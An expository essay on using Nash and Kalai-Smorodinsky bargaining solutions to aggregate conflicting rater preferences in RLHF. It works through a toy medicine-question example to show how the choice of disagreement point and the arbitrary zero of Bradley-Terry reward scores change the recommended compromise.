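# Choosing the disagreement point when bargaining over conflicting preferences in AI alignment

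## Conflicting feedback as a bargaining problem

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies which outcome several parties should settle on when each prefers a different one. The mathematician John Nash gave it its modern form in a 1950 paper. Nash's rule and most later ones need two inputs: the outcomes the parties could reach by agreeing, and the outcome if they do not agree. The second input supplies the disagreement point, from which the rules measure each party's gain. In a market, the disagreement point is usually clear. If a buyer and a seller cannot agree on a price, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the goods.

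Developers of AI systems face the same kind of conflict, because the people whose feedback shapes a model want different things from it. But these people have no set fallback if they disagree. The developer trains a model regardless, and the training procedure doesn't determine which model counts as the result of no agreement. Somebody has to choose the disagreement point, and that choice can change the compromise a bargaining rule recommends.

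### How models learn from comparisons

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use human judgments to steer its behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Raters see a prompt and two candidate responses and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If the scores are equal, the odds are even. If one score is a point higher, raters choose that response about 73% of the time.

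The developer then trains the language model itself against these scores. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, because for every prompt it assigns a probability to each possible response. Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected r − (1/β) × KL(policy, reference policy).

The reference policy is the model before this training step, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones. A small β keeps the model close to the reference policy. Increasing β shifts more probability toward high-scoring responses, and when β is large, even a small gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability.

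All of this assumes that raters share one underlying set of preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) spells out. In practice, their preferences often differ. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, give the example of controversial social questions, where some users want a direct answer and others want the model to avoid harm and stereotypes. The fitting procedure can't represent this split, because it treats both kinds of judgment as noisy measurements of the same preferences and gives each response a single score.

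The reward model's score is therefore a compromise that nobody bargained over. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any score to each response, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. The ranking therefore depends on who the raters are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that when labels are pooled from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained policy reflects an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

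### Two groups and four replies

In an invented example, two groups judge replies to one contested type of prompt, such as questions about exceeding the labelled dose of a medicine. Group 1 wants information, while Group 2 worries about what people will do with it. The model can give a full answer (F), a qualified answer (Q), a cautious referral to someone qualified (C) or a refusal (R). The first two columns of numbers show how much each group values each reply, and the other three show totals used below.

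| Reply | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Sum with group 2 × 10 | Sum with group 1 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, full answer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Q, qualified answer | 8 | 5 | 13 | 58 | 85 |
| C, cautious referral | 2 | 8 | 10 | 82 | 28 |
| R, refusal | 0 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 6 |

The current model gives a mixture of replies whose average, D, is worth 8 to group 1 and 2 to group 2, written (8, 2). A harmful response, X, is worth (−10, 0). X is left off the list for now, but whether it belongs there matters a good deal.

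Suppose an ordinary reward model is trained on comparisons from these two groups. Each rater always picks the reply that their group values more, and every pair of replies comes up equally often. Group 1 ranks the replies F, Q, C, R, and group 2 ranks them C, R, Q, F. If the groups supply equal numbers of raters, C wins two thirds of its comparisons, F and Q win half of theirs, and R wins a third, so the reward model scores C, the referral, highest. Once group 1 supplies more than 60% of the labels, F, the full answer, scores highest. Q does not score highest at any split, although it has the largest total in the table, because group 2 ranks refusal above Q and a ranking does not include how small the difference is (6 against 5).

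### The bargaining problem

In bargaining theory, the two groups are parties. A party can be a person, a group or a moral view, so long as its preferences enter the bargain. The numbers in the table are utilities, which describe a party's preferences over gambles. Group 1 assigns 10 to F, 8 to Q and 0 to R, which means it is indifferent between Q for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of R. Multiplying all of group 1's utilities by ten, or adding three to each, would leave it indifferent between the same gambles. The zero and unit of a utility scale are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

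A policy assigns probabilities, so the model can mix the four rows of the table. It can give F half the time and Q half the time, which is worth (9, 2.5) on average, or split its replies between Q and C for (5, 6.5). The feasible set is the set of all pairs of utilities that some policy can produce. It is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A policy can reach any point on that line by mixing the two ends in the right proportion. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that theorists want convexity because, together with closedness, which means that the set includes its own edge, it guarantees that Nash's rule has exactly one answer.

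The argument for convexity works only if a party cares solely about how often each reply occurs, so that its utility from a mix is the average of the replies' utilities, weighted by their frequency. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) uses the same averaging to study fair decision rules and explicitly treats it as an assumption. The assumption fails for a party that minds the randomness itself, for instance because two users with the same question get different answers.

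The parties need only bargain over the feasible set's Pareto frontier, the points from which no party can gain unless another loses. Here the frontier consists of straight lines from F to Q and from Q to C. Refusal is not on it, because the referral is better for both groups. D is not on it either. One way to reach D is to answer in full three times out of four and refer the user elsewhere the fourth time, which gives group 1 exactly what Q gives it but group 2 three points less. The groups could therefore improve on the present model, so they have a reason to bargain.

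A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) distinguishes the disagreement point from the fallback, two terms that much writing on the subject blurs together. The fallback is what happens if the parties fail to agree, and the disagreement point is the list of utilities they get from it. Here, the disagreement point is (0, 6) if the fallback is refusal and (8, 2) if the fallback is that the model carries on as before.

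### Why adding utilities is not enough

Choosing the option with the largest total utility requires no disagreement point, and there is a serious argument for it. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if the individuals and the group all follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If everyone is treated alike, the weights are equal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies this argument to human feedback.

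Equal weights can favor different outcomes depending on the units used for each group's utilities, so choosing units amounts to choosing weights. Harsanyi's theorem, as Peitler and Schlag point out, does not determine the weights. In the table, the sum of utilities is largest at Q. Multiplying group 2's utilities by 10 doesn't change its preferences, but it moves the largest sum to C. Multiplying group 1's utilities by 10 instead moves it to F. Q keeps the largest sum as long as one point for group 2 counts for more than 0.4 and less than 2 points for group 1. The two groups' preferences don't determine whether the true exchange rate between their points lies in that range, or whether there is a true rate.

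Adding the two parties' utilities would make sense if they were measured in a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) identifies when they are, and finds that a planner who meets conditions in the tradition of the economist Kenneth Arrow will then always maximise the sum. Even utilities expressed in money at common reference prices can lack a common unit, and adding them can reverse the conclusion about a policy. Raters who mark one response as better than another do not express their preferences in money or any other unit.

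Peitler and Schlag offer a different repair, which they derive from axioms close to Arrow's. It sets each party's worst outcome on the menu to 0 and its best to 1, then adds the results. For the four replies, the totals are 1 for F, 1.425 for Q, 1.2 for C and 0.75 for R, and Q wins whatever units the groups started with. But the totals now depend on which outcomes are on the menu. For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag limit the menu to alternatives that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, because no party would agree to less, so their method needs a fallback just as the bargaining rules do. If the fallback is refusal, only policies that give group 2 at least 6 remain, and the normalised sum is then largest at C.

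### What the bargaining rules need instead

The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Its main alternative, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Neither solution depends on the units in which each party's utility is measured. If all of group 2's utilities grow tenfold, including those in the disagreement point, every product of gains also grows tenfold, so the same outcome still has the largest product. The fractions do not change. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows that, in a game between self-interested players, rescaling one player's utility changes a measure of efficiency based on the sum of utilities but not one based on Nash's product.

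(The Nash solution is not the better-known Nash equilibrium, and *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) warns that the two have little or nothing to do with each other. The warning is useful in alignment, where a training method with the name "Nash learning from human feedback" looks for an equilibrium between competing policies and involves no disagreement point.)

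Peitler and Schlag object to both rules. Suppose one reply is worth (1, 0), another is worth (0, 1), and both parties get 0 if they disagree. Both rules choose a coin toss between the replies, worth (0.5, 0.5), over either reply. An arbitrator who follows the axioms of expected utility cannot rank the options that way. If the toss is better than the first reply, the second reply must be better than the first, and by the same reasoning the first must be better than the second. This matters in training because expected reward follows the same axioms. A reward model can score two replies equally, but it can never score a mix of them above both, so it could not single out a bargain partway between Q and C. It is less clear whether that counts against the bargaining rules or against the single score. Drawing lots is an old way to be fair when one side would otherwise lose everything, and anyone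 who accepts it has already given up one of the axioms.

Bargaining has entered the alignment literature. Cai and colleagues list bargaining objectives among the existing ways to handle conflicting groups, but caution that results depend strongly on the designer's choice of welfare function. The philosopher Harry Lloyd has proposed a bargain as the target for AI. The disagreement point gets less attention than the bargaining formula. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes it as the fallback that "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". He makes the remark in passing and surveys no systems to support it.

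To illustrate Nash welfare, the product of utilities, Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives every annotator 2 with one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The first has the higher product, since 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1. The example mentions no fallback, but multiplying raw utilities measures gains from zero, so zero is the disagreement point. Adding 10 to every utility of the annotators who got 1 from the second response doesn't change their preferences. But if the disagreement point stays at zero, the products become 2 × 12 = 24 and 3 × 11 = 33, and the second response now has the higher product.

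Some designers do specify the disagreement point. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), on prediction models that must serve several groups fairly, treats the groups as bargaining players and uses each group's results under a baseline predictor as the disagreement point. For a language model, the nearest equivalent might be the reference policy or a refusal, and the choice greatly changes each group's bargaining position. Measured from D, the qualified answer Q gives group 2 three more points and leaves group 1 no worse off. Measured from refusal, Q gives group 1 eight more points but leaves group 2 one point worse off, so group 2 has good reason to reject it.

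## How the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions work

Suppose somebody has already decided that users will get an error message if the two groups fail to agree. Both groups value this outcome at 0, so the disagreement point d is (0, 0). This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple, and nobody has proposed such a fallback for a real model. Adding the error message to the model's options widens the feasible set, but the Pareto frontier still runs from F (10, 0) through Q (8, 5) to C (2, 8).

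### Multiplying the gains

Write u₁ and u₂ for the two groups' utilities from an outcome, and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities from the fallback. The Nash solution is the feasible point that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among the points that leave neither group below its disagreement utility. A third party would add a third factor. With d = (0, 0), the product is 0 for F, 40 for Q, 16 for C and 0 for R. No mix of replies does better than 40, so the Nash solution is Q, the qualified answer.

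A small move along the frontier raises the product when one group's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. At Q the gains are 8 and 5. Moving toward C takes two points from group 1 for each point it gives group 2, so group 1's gain falls by 25% while group 2's rises by 20%. Moving toward F takes away half of group 2's gain for each point it gives group 1, and that point raises group 1's gain by only 12.5%. Both moves therefore lower the product.

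*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives an example of barter. Bill and Jack each own a few objects, have no money and value the objects differently. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5. These numbers can't be compared to decide who got the better deal, because each is on its owner's private scale.

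### Four axioms and a proof

Why multiply? Nash started from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only the product meets them all.

Pareto efficiency means that the parties don't settle on an outcome if another feasible one is better for both. Symmetry means that they get equal utilities if swapping them leaves the bargaining problem unchanged. Scale invariance means that changing the zero or unit of one party's utility, including at the disagreement point, doesn't change the chosen outcome. Nash built this in by setting each party's utility from no agreement to zero and leaving the unit free, rather than listing it as a numbered axiom. Contraction independence means that removing options that were not chosen doesn't change the choice.

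The proof is geometric, and the four replies are enough to follow it.

1. Find the point with the largest product of gains. There is only one, because if two points tied, the point halfway between them would have a larger product and convexity makes it feasible. Here the point is Q.
2. Change the units so that both gains at this point equal 1. Dividing group 1's utilities by 8 and group 2's by 5 turns Q into (1, 1), F into (1.25, 0), C into (0.25, 1.6) and R into (0, 1.2).
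3. No feasible point now has a sum above 2. If one did, a short step from (1, 1) toward it would raise the product above 1, and 1 is already the maximum. The sums are 1.25 for F, 2 for Q, 1.85 for C and 1.2 for R.
4. The whole feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Draw a large square around the set, with one side on that line and its two halves mirroring each other across the diagonal u₁ = u₂. If every point in the square were feasible, symmetry would require equal utilities and efficiency would require a point on the line. Only (1, 1) satisfies both.
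5. Now remove everything in the square that the parties can't actually reach. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by contraction independence it remains the choice. Changing back to the old units gives Q.

Step 3 also connects Nash's rule to adding utilities. In the new units, Q has the largest sum as well as equal gains. Those units count one point for group 2 as 8/5 = 1.6 points for group 1, which is within the range of exchange rates at which Q has the largest sum. So the Nash solution maximises a weighted sum, but the weights come from the bargaining problem itself. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two groups' gains over the disagreement point, so it partly depends on which disagreement point is chosen.

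### Weights

Dropping symmetry leaves room for parties that count unequally. The rule then maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^θ × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−θ),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of group 1. Equal weights give back the original formula. With d = (0, 0), Q remains the choice for any θ between 4/9 and 4/5. Below that range the bargain slides toward the referral, and above it toward the full answer.

In a model that serves the public, group size is an obvious candidate for θ, and *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) uses group sizes as the exponents in the product. In economics the weight usually stands for bargaining power, which researchers have to estimate. *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, 2023) lists estimates of the consumer's weight in closely related models of trade, and even those that assume Nash's rule range from 0.315 to 0.92. With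 a range that wide, it is risky to take the exponent straight from the literature.

### Equal fractions of the greatest gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, changed one axiom and got a different rule. Let m₁ be the most that group 1 could get from any outcome that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, and m₂ the same for group 2. Together they form the ideal point, which usually isn't feasible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the frontier point where

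(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point crosses the frontier. In the example, the ideal point is (10, 8), and the line crosses the frontier between Q and C at (6.92, 5.54), where each group gets about 69% of its greatest possible gain. To reach this point, the model gives the qualified answer about 82% of the time and the referral otherwise.

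The new axiom, individual monotonicity, replaces contraction independence. Suppose new options leave the first party's greatest possible gain unchanged, and at every utility level the first party could get, the second party can now get at least as much as before. The axiom requires that the second party not end up worse off.

Nash's rule violates this condition. Suppose the model learns to give a full answer with an overdose warning, W, worth (10, 4.5). Group 1's best possible result is still 10. For any given amount that group 1 gets, group 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But W has a product of 45, compared with 40 for Q, so the Nash solution moves to W and group 2 drops from 5 to 4.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (7.17, 5.74), which is better for both groups. *Maximin Relative Improvement* uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to train prediction models,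 and a main argument it gives for this choice is that a more expressive model can harm some groups under Nash's rule.

Kalai-Smorodinsky, in turn, violates contraction independence. Removing the full answer F, which the solution did not use, lowers Group 1's best possible result from 10 to 8. This tilts the line to the ideal point and moves the solution from (6.92, 5.54) to (6, 6), while the Nash solution stays at Q.

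*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can be. It rescales every two-party problem so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the ideal point is at (1, 1). On this scale, the largest possible distance between the two solutions is about 0.37. It occurs when the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (½, 1) and (0, 1), so that the second party can get its maximum while the first still gets half of its own. Nash's rule picks (½, 1) there, and Kalai-Smorodinsky picks (⅔, ⅔). In the earlier example, the two solutions are about 0.13 apart on the same scale. An outcome that maximises the sum can be as far as 0.71 from either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

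### Objections to the axioms

Nash meant his solution to show what each bargainer should expect to get if both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other. Raters who label a model's replies don't bargain with each other, so a developer who applies the solution to their preferences is acting more like an arbitrator. Some of its axioms are harder to defend for that use than for the one Nash intended.

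Pareto efficiency, by contrast, is weak as a prediction, since real bargainers sometimes miss deals that would benefit both sides. This happened in 9% of negotiations in an experiment by Duffy and colleagues. An arbitrator has little reason to copy that failure. The axiom also adds little to the other three, which together imply it if both parties must gain and are free to forgo utility. Suppose a rule chose (4, 2.5), exactly half of Q. If both groups' utilities were rescaled to half their values, scale invariance would require the choice to halve too, to (2, 1.25). But the halved set lies inside the original set and still contains (4, 2.5), so contraction independence would require the choice to stay at (4, 2.5). This contradiction rules out (4, 2.5), and a similar argument rules out every other inefficient compromise in which both parties gain.

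Symmetry is harder to accept when one group has a thousand times as many members as the other. Weights can correct for this, but the result can then depend on how the designer sorts people into groups. If group 1 becomes five parties with identical preferences and every party has equal weight, those preferences carry 5/6 of the total weight, and the Nash solution moves from (8, 5) to (8.33, 4.17). Weighting parties by the number of people in them avoids this. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't move when a group splits into identical parts, because it equalizes the fraction of the maximum possible gain that each party gets. In its standard form, though, it doesn't account for how many people hold a preference.

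The objection to scale invariance is that it discards comparisons people make. If a reply mildly annoys group 1 and frightens group 2, an arbitrator might want to give the fright more weight, but neither rule can use that information. The only information left about how strongly each party feels is its attitude to gambles, and this can push the result in an odd direction. Suppose two people divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One person's utility equals the amount of money they receive, and the other's, because they dislike risk, equals the square root of the amount. Nash's rule gives the cautious person about $33, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives them about $38. This makes sense as a prediction, because someone who fears a breakdown settles for less, but that fear is a poor reason for an arbitrator to award them less.

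The best reply is that treating raw numbers as comparable can be worse. *Maximin Relative Improvement* gives an example from the American Community Survey, in which a single model predicts the income of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Age is about ten times as informative for the non-white workers. Minimising the larger of the two groups' shortfalls from their best possible model, in raw units, gives the non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but leaves the white workers with −74%, which is worse than having no information about age. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both groups 57%. The example shows that a common unit needs its own justification, but it doesn't prove that scale invariance is right.

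Contraction independence has drawn criticism since the 1950s. Nash argued that if two rational people would agree on an outcome from a large set, they should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore the options they wouldn't choose. Supporters of Kalai-Smorodinsky reply that unused options still affect what a party can reasonably claim. For example, Group 1 gives up more by accepting a compromise if a full answer was possible than if nobody could have provided one. Real bargainers seem to respond to options they don't take. *Effect of reduced opportunities on bargaining outcomes*, an experiment with parties of unequal status, identified a behavioural mechanism by which removing options changes agreements.

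One practical argument favors the Nash solution in AI training. A language model can produce an enormous range of replies, and somebody has to decide which ones go on the list. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, adding a reply that one group loves can improve that group's result even if nobody will choose that reply. Individual monotonicity also has a practical advantage, because models keep acquiring new abilities and a group that loses from an improvement would have reason to oppose it. Neither argument is decisive, and which one matters more probably depends on whether the list of replies or the model's abilities will change more often.

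### Three or more parties

Nash's axioms and formula carry over to any number of parties, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can fail with three. Suppose a model has only two replies besides the fallback, which is worth 0 to everyone. The first reply is worth 1 to parties 1 and 3, and the second is worth 1 to parties 2 and 3. The greatest possible gain is 1 for each party. A coin toss between the replies gives parties 1 and 2 half of their greatest gain and gives party 3 all of it. Every mix gives party 3 as much as the other two combined, so the three fractions are equal only when all of them are zero, and the rule, read literally, leads to no agreement.

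A common fix is to maximise the smallest fraction instead of making all the fractions equal. Here that gives (½, ½, 1). But if party 3 could also throw away some of its utility, (½, ½, ½) would tie with this outcome, although it is worse for party 3 and no better for the others. The leximin version avoids this problem by maximising the smallest fraction first, then using the second smallest to break ties, and so on.

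Leximin gives a single efficient answer, but it can't satisfy all the original axioms. As *Maximin Relative Improvement* recounts, Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that with three or more parties no rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity together. Haruo Imai's 1983 characterisation of leximin uses a weaker monotonicity condition and adds a form of contraction independence that applies only when the ideal point stays the same. *Maximin Relative Improvement* leaves open how to compute the leximin solution efficiently for many groups. This is a real disadvantage for a developer with dozens of groups, and one that Nash's rule doesn't have.

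### What each rule needs

The egalitarian solution gives all parties the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. The table includes it and the sum for comparison. The last column shows each rule's choice when group 2's utilities are multiplied by ten, as in the earlier test, converted back to the old units.

| Rule | Needs a disagreement point | Needs common units | Choice with d = (0, 0) | Choice after group 2 × 10 |
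|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes | (8, 5) | (2, 8) |
| Nash | Yes | No | (8, 5) | (8, 5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | (6.92, 5.54) | (6.92, 5.54) |
| Egalitarian | Yes | Yes | (6, 6) | (9.62, 0.96) |

With the new units, the product at Q is 8 × 50 = 400, still the largest. The ideal point becomes (10, 80), and the line from d to it crosses the frontier at the same mix of replies. Shifting the zero of a group's utility scale also leaves both solutions unchanged, as long as the disagreement point shifts with it. Adding 3 to all of group 1's utilities moves d to (3, 0), and the gains over d stay the same.

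The egalitarian solution is the most sensitive of the four to the change of units, after which it gives group 2 less than a fifth of what it had before. But the rule is attractive when the parties' gains share a unit, because it satisfies contraction independence and a stronger form of monotonicity, in which no party ever loses when the feasible set grows.

Some rules generate their own disagreement point from the feasible set, but Nash's rule and Kalai-Smorodinsky cannot start without one.

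### Why a better fallback helps a party

Suppose the error message now includes a poison helpline's phone number, and group 2 values the message at 3 instead of 0. Group 1 still values it at 0, so the disagreement point is now (0, 3). The replies are the same as before, and nobody intends to use the fallback.

At Q, group 2's gain has shrunk from 5 to 2, so one more point would raise it by 50% instead of 20%. Group 1 would still lose 25% of its gain, so the Nash solution now moves toward C. It stops at (6, 6), where another step of the same size in either direction takes a third of one group's gain and adds a third to the other's. Group 2 ends up with 6 instead of 5, although neither what it wants nor what the model can do has changed. A better fallback doesn't always change the outcome, though. Because Q is a corner of the frontier, improving group 2's fallback by up to one point would have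 left the Nash solution at Q.

Raising group 2's disagreement utility affects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in two ways. The higher starting point by itself would move the solution to (6, 6). The full answer also now leaves group 2 below its disagreement utility, so it no longer counts toward group 1's ideal, and the most group 1 can get falls from 10 to 8.8. With both effects, the solution becomes (5.62, 6.19).

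William Thomson proved in 1987 that this holds generally. Under either rule, a party never ends up with less when its disagreement utility rises and everything else stays the same. Each party therefore has a stake in which fallback the designer chooses, and sometimes a reason to misstate how much it values the fallback. Switching from Nash to Kalai-Smorodinsky at d = (0, 0) took about one point from group 1, while keeping Nash's rule and making the fallback slightly better for group 2 took two.

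Real bargainers respond less to the disagreement point than the theory predicts. Duffy and colleagues review experiments by Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich in which people often split the money equally, whatever each side would get without a deal. Other experiments, by Ken Binmore and co-workers, support a rule called "deal-me-out", which divides the money equally unless that leaves someone below their outside option, in which case that person gets exactly their outside option. The fallback is then a floor, and raising it has no effect until it exceeds an equal share. In the example, if points were comparable between groups, a fallback of 3 for group 2 would not change an equal division at (6, 6). A developer could adopt such a floor for a model, but only by giving up scale invariance, because equal division needs a common unit.

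### Which compromises people favour

Moore and colleagues asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals from a health department. Each proposal gave three groups of equal size some benefit, such as a cheaper visit or a shorter wait. In one scenario, the first proposal saves the groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second saves them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saves each group $51. The second proposal has the largest sum of savings, and the third has by far the largest product.

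The main test used 18 scenarios in which the two rules recommend different proposals, with 216 answers in each of four conditions. In each of the three conditions where participants saw charts, 145 to 165 answers went to the proposal with the largest product and 24 to 38 to the one with the largest sum. Without charts, the counts were 116 and 37. One type of chart displayed sums as areas, which should have favoured the sum, but participants still chose the largest product more often. Their answers also favoured the product over a rule that maximises the smallest benefit and over sums with a penalty for inequality.

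This is decent evidence that people dislike the sum in such cases, but it is weaker evidence for multiplication. All the benefits in these scenarios were 1, 51 or 101, and with those numbers the two rules can only give different results if the proposal with the larger sum leaves at least one group with a benefit of 1. Participants may simply not have considered such a proposal a compromise. The answers without charts were also noisy. When both rules selected the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers matched it, compared with the 44 expected from guessing. The rules also seem to rarely give different results outside the laboratory. Moore and colleagues found that they did so in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars.

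More important for AI training, the participants already had a disagreement point. Every proposal described a saving or an improvement, so the natural fallback was that nothing changes, and the product used gains measured from that point. The experiment didn't test whether people would still favour the product if they first had to decide what counts as no agreement.

Duffy and colleagues had students bargain for real money. A buyer and a seller had two minutes to agree on a quantity of a good and a payment in tokens, and both got nothing if they failed. Each student played 30 rounds. The treatments varied the number of tokens the buyer had. With 315 tokens, the buyer could afford any sensible deal, while 60 or 30 tokens limited what the seller could receive. This limit makes the rules give different outcomes. The table shows the buyer's gain in points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky column is calculated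 from the experiment's value and cost functions.

| Buyer's tokens | Observed average | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 54.4 | about 57 |
| 60 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 58.2 | about 60 |
| 315 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

The students came close to equal gains every time, but buyers who made the first offer asked for a share almost nine percentage points larger than the one they finally accepted. The near-equal split therefore came from haggling rather than immediate agreement on what was fair.

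The results of this experiment don't support a solution closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky, although Steinerberger cites the experiment as if they did. Duffy and colleagues tested Nash's solution against Kalai's later proportional solution, which with equal weights is the egalitarian one. The egalitarian solution coincides with Kalai-Smorodinsky only when both sides have the same maximum gain. With 60 tokens, the buyer could gain at most about 103 points and the seller about 55, and Kalai-Smorodinsky then fits the results even worse than Nash's solution does.

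The students could compare their gains directly because the screen showed both players' points for every offer, and a point was worth the same amount of money to each of them. People apparently disregard scale invariance under those conditions, and Duffy and colleagues cite other bargaining experiments in which that axiom also did badly. Raters have no common unit like this, so a developer can't equalise their gains as the students did without first deciding what a point is worth to each group.

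## Why preference comparisons do not reveal a zero point

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both require knowing how much each group values the fallback. A developer who trains a separate reward model for each group cannot read this value off the scores, because the scores are learned from comparisons between responses, and comparisons give information only about differences.

### A constant that cancels

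Write r(x, y) for one group's score for response y to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater from this group prefers y to another response y′ is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Now add a constant c(x) to the group's score for every response to this prompt. The difference between two scores becomes

[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′),

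so every predicted probability stays the same, and the old and new scores fit any set of comparisons equally well. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. With unlimited data the developer would know every P exactly, and log(P / (1 − P)) would then give every difference between scores, but nothing more. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt and from group to group, so two groups and a thousand prompts leave two thousand numbers open.

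A trained reward model still outputs definite numbers, so something other than the comparisons must set their overall level. This may be the arbitrary starting point of training or an extra term in the loss. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty on squared scores, weighted so that near-duplicate responses count for less. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the fit to the comparisons, so the penalty alone determines that constant, and the penalty is smallest when the weighted average score is zero.

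In ordinary training, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, with or without the KL penalty, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected score. It also doesn't change which policy maximizes the sum of two groups' scores. In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) recall a result about a standard family of welfare functions that includes both the sum and the product. The sum is the only member unaffected by shifts in one party's zero, and the product is the only member unaffected by changes in one party's unit. A developer who replaces the sum with the product to avoid depending on units therefore makes the outcome depend on where each party's zero is set.

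### Adding 20 points to one group's scores

Suppose the two groups' reward models reproduce the utilities of the four replies exactly, and the developer maximises the product of the raw scores. This selects Q, the qualified answer, worth (8, 5). The developer then retrains group 2's model, which raises all its scores by 20 points. The raters' preferences haven't changed, and the new model predicts the same choices as the old one. But the products are now 10 × 20 = 200 for F, 8 × 25 = 200 for Q and 2 × 28 = 56 for C, and an even mix of F and Q has a higher product, 9 × 22.5 = 202.5. The developer therefore chooses the mix, which is worth (9, 2.5) in the original units, half as much for group 2 as Q.

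Multiplying the shifted scores is the same as keeping the original units and putting the disagreement point at (0, −20). No reply in the example is worth that little to group 2, since even the harmful response X is worth 0 to it. Measured from −20, the five points that Q gives group 2 are a small percentage of its apparent gain, so losing them barely lowers the product. Adding 15 or less would have left the choice at Q, while adding 25 or more moves it to the full answer, which is worth nothing to group 2. If group 1's scores rise by 20 instead, the choice moves to the referral, worth (2, 8). In each case, the accidental shift hurts the group whose scores went up. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same weakness, since adding 20 to group 2's scores moves it from (6.92, 5.54) to (8.49, 3.77).

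Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because the replies' scores rose by 20 while the disagreement point stayed fixed. If group 2's model also scored the fallback, that score would rise by 20 too, and every gain would stay the same.

Scale invariance does make the choice of unit irrelevant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a group whose raters choose more consistently gets larger score differences. If group 2's raters became so consistent that all their score differences doubled, the Nash solution would not change, provided that the gap between each reply and the fallback also doubled.

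### Scores are not yet utilities

The bargaining rules assume utilities that describe preferences over gambles, whereas a Bradley–Terry score describes how predictably people choose. Group 1's utility for Q is 80% of the way from refusal to the full answer. Suppose its raters choose F over Q 60% of the time and Q over refusal 99% of the time. The corresponding score differences are about 0.41 and 4.60, which puts Q 92% of the way up. Both percentages can be correct, because raters can easily tell an answer from a refusal and so choose consistently, but that consistency doesn't show how much the choice matters to them. For example, a rater may reject the reply with a typo nearly every time and hardly care about typos.

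If raters always give the same answer to the same comparison, as in the first version of the example, the fitted score differences grow without limit and the comparisons determine only an order. Scale invariance does not solve these problems, because it covers only changes to the zero point and unit, not a scale that stretches some differences more than others.

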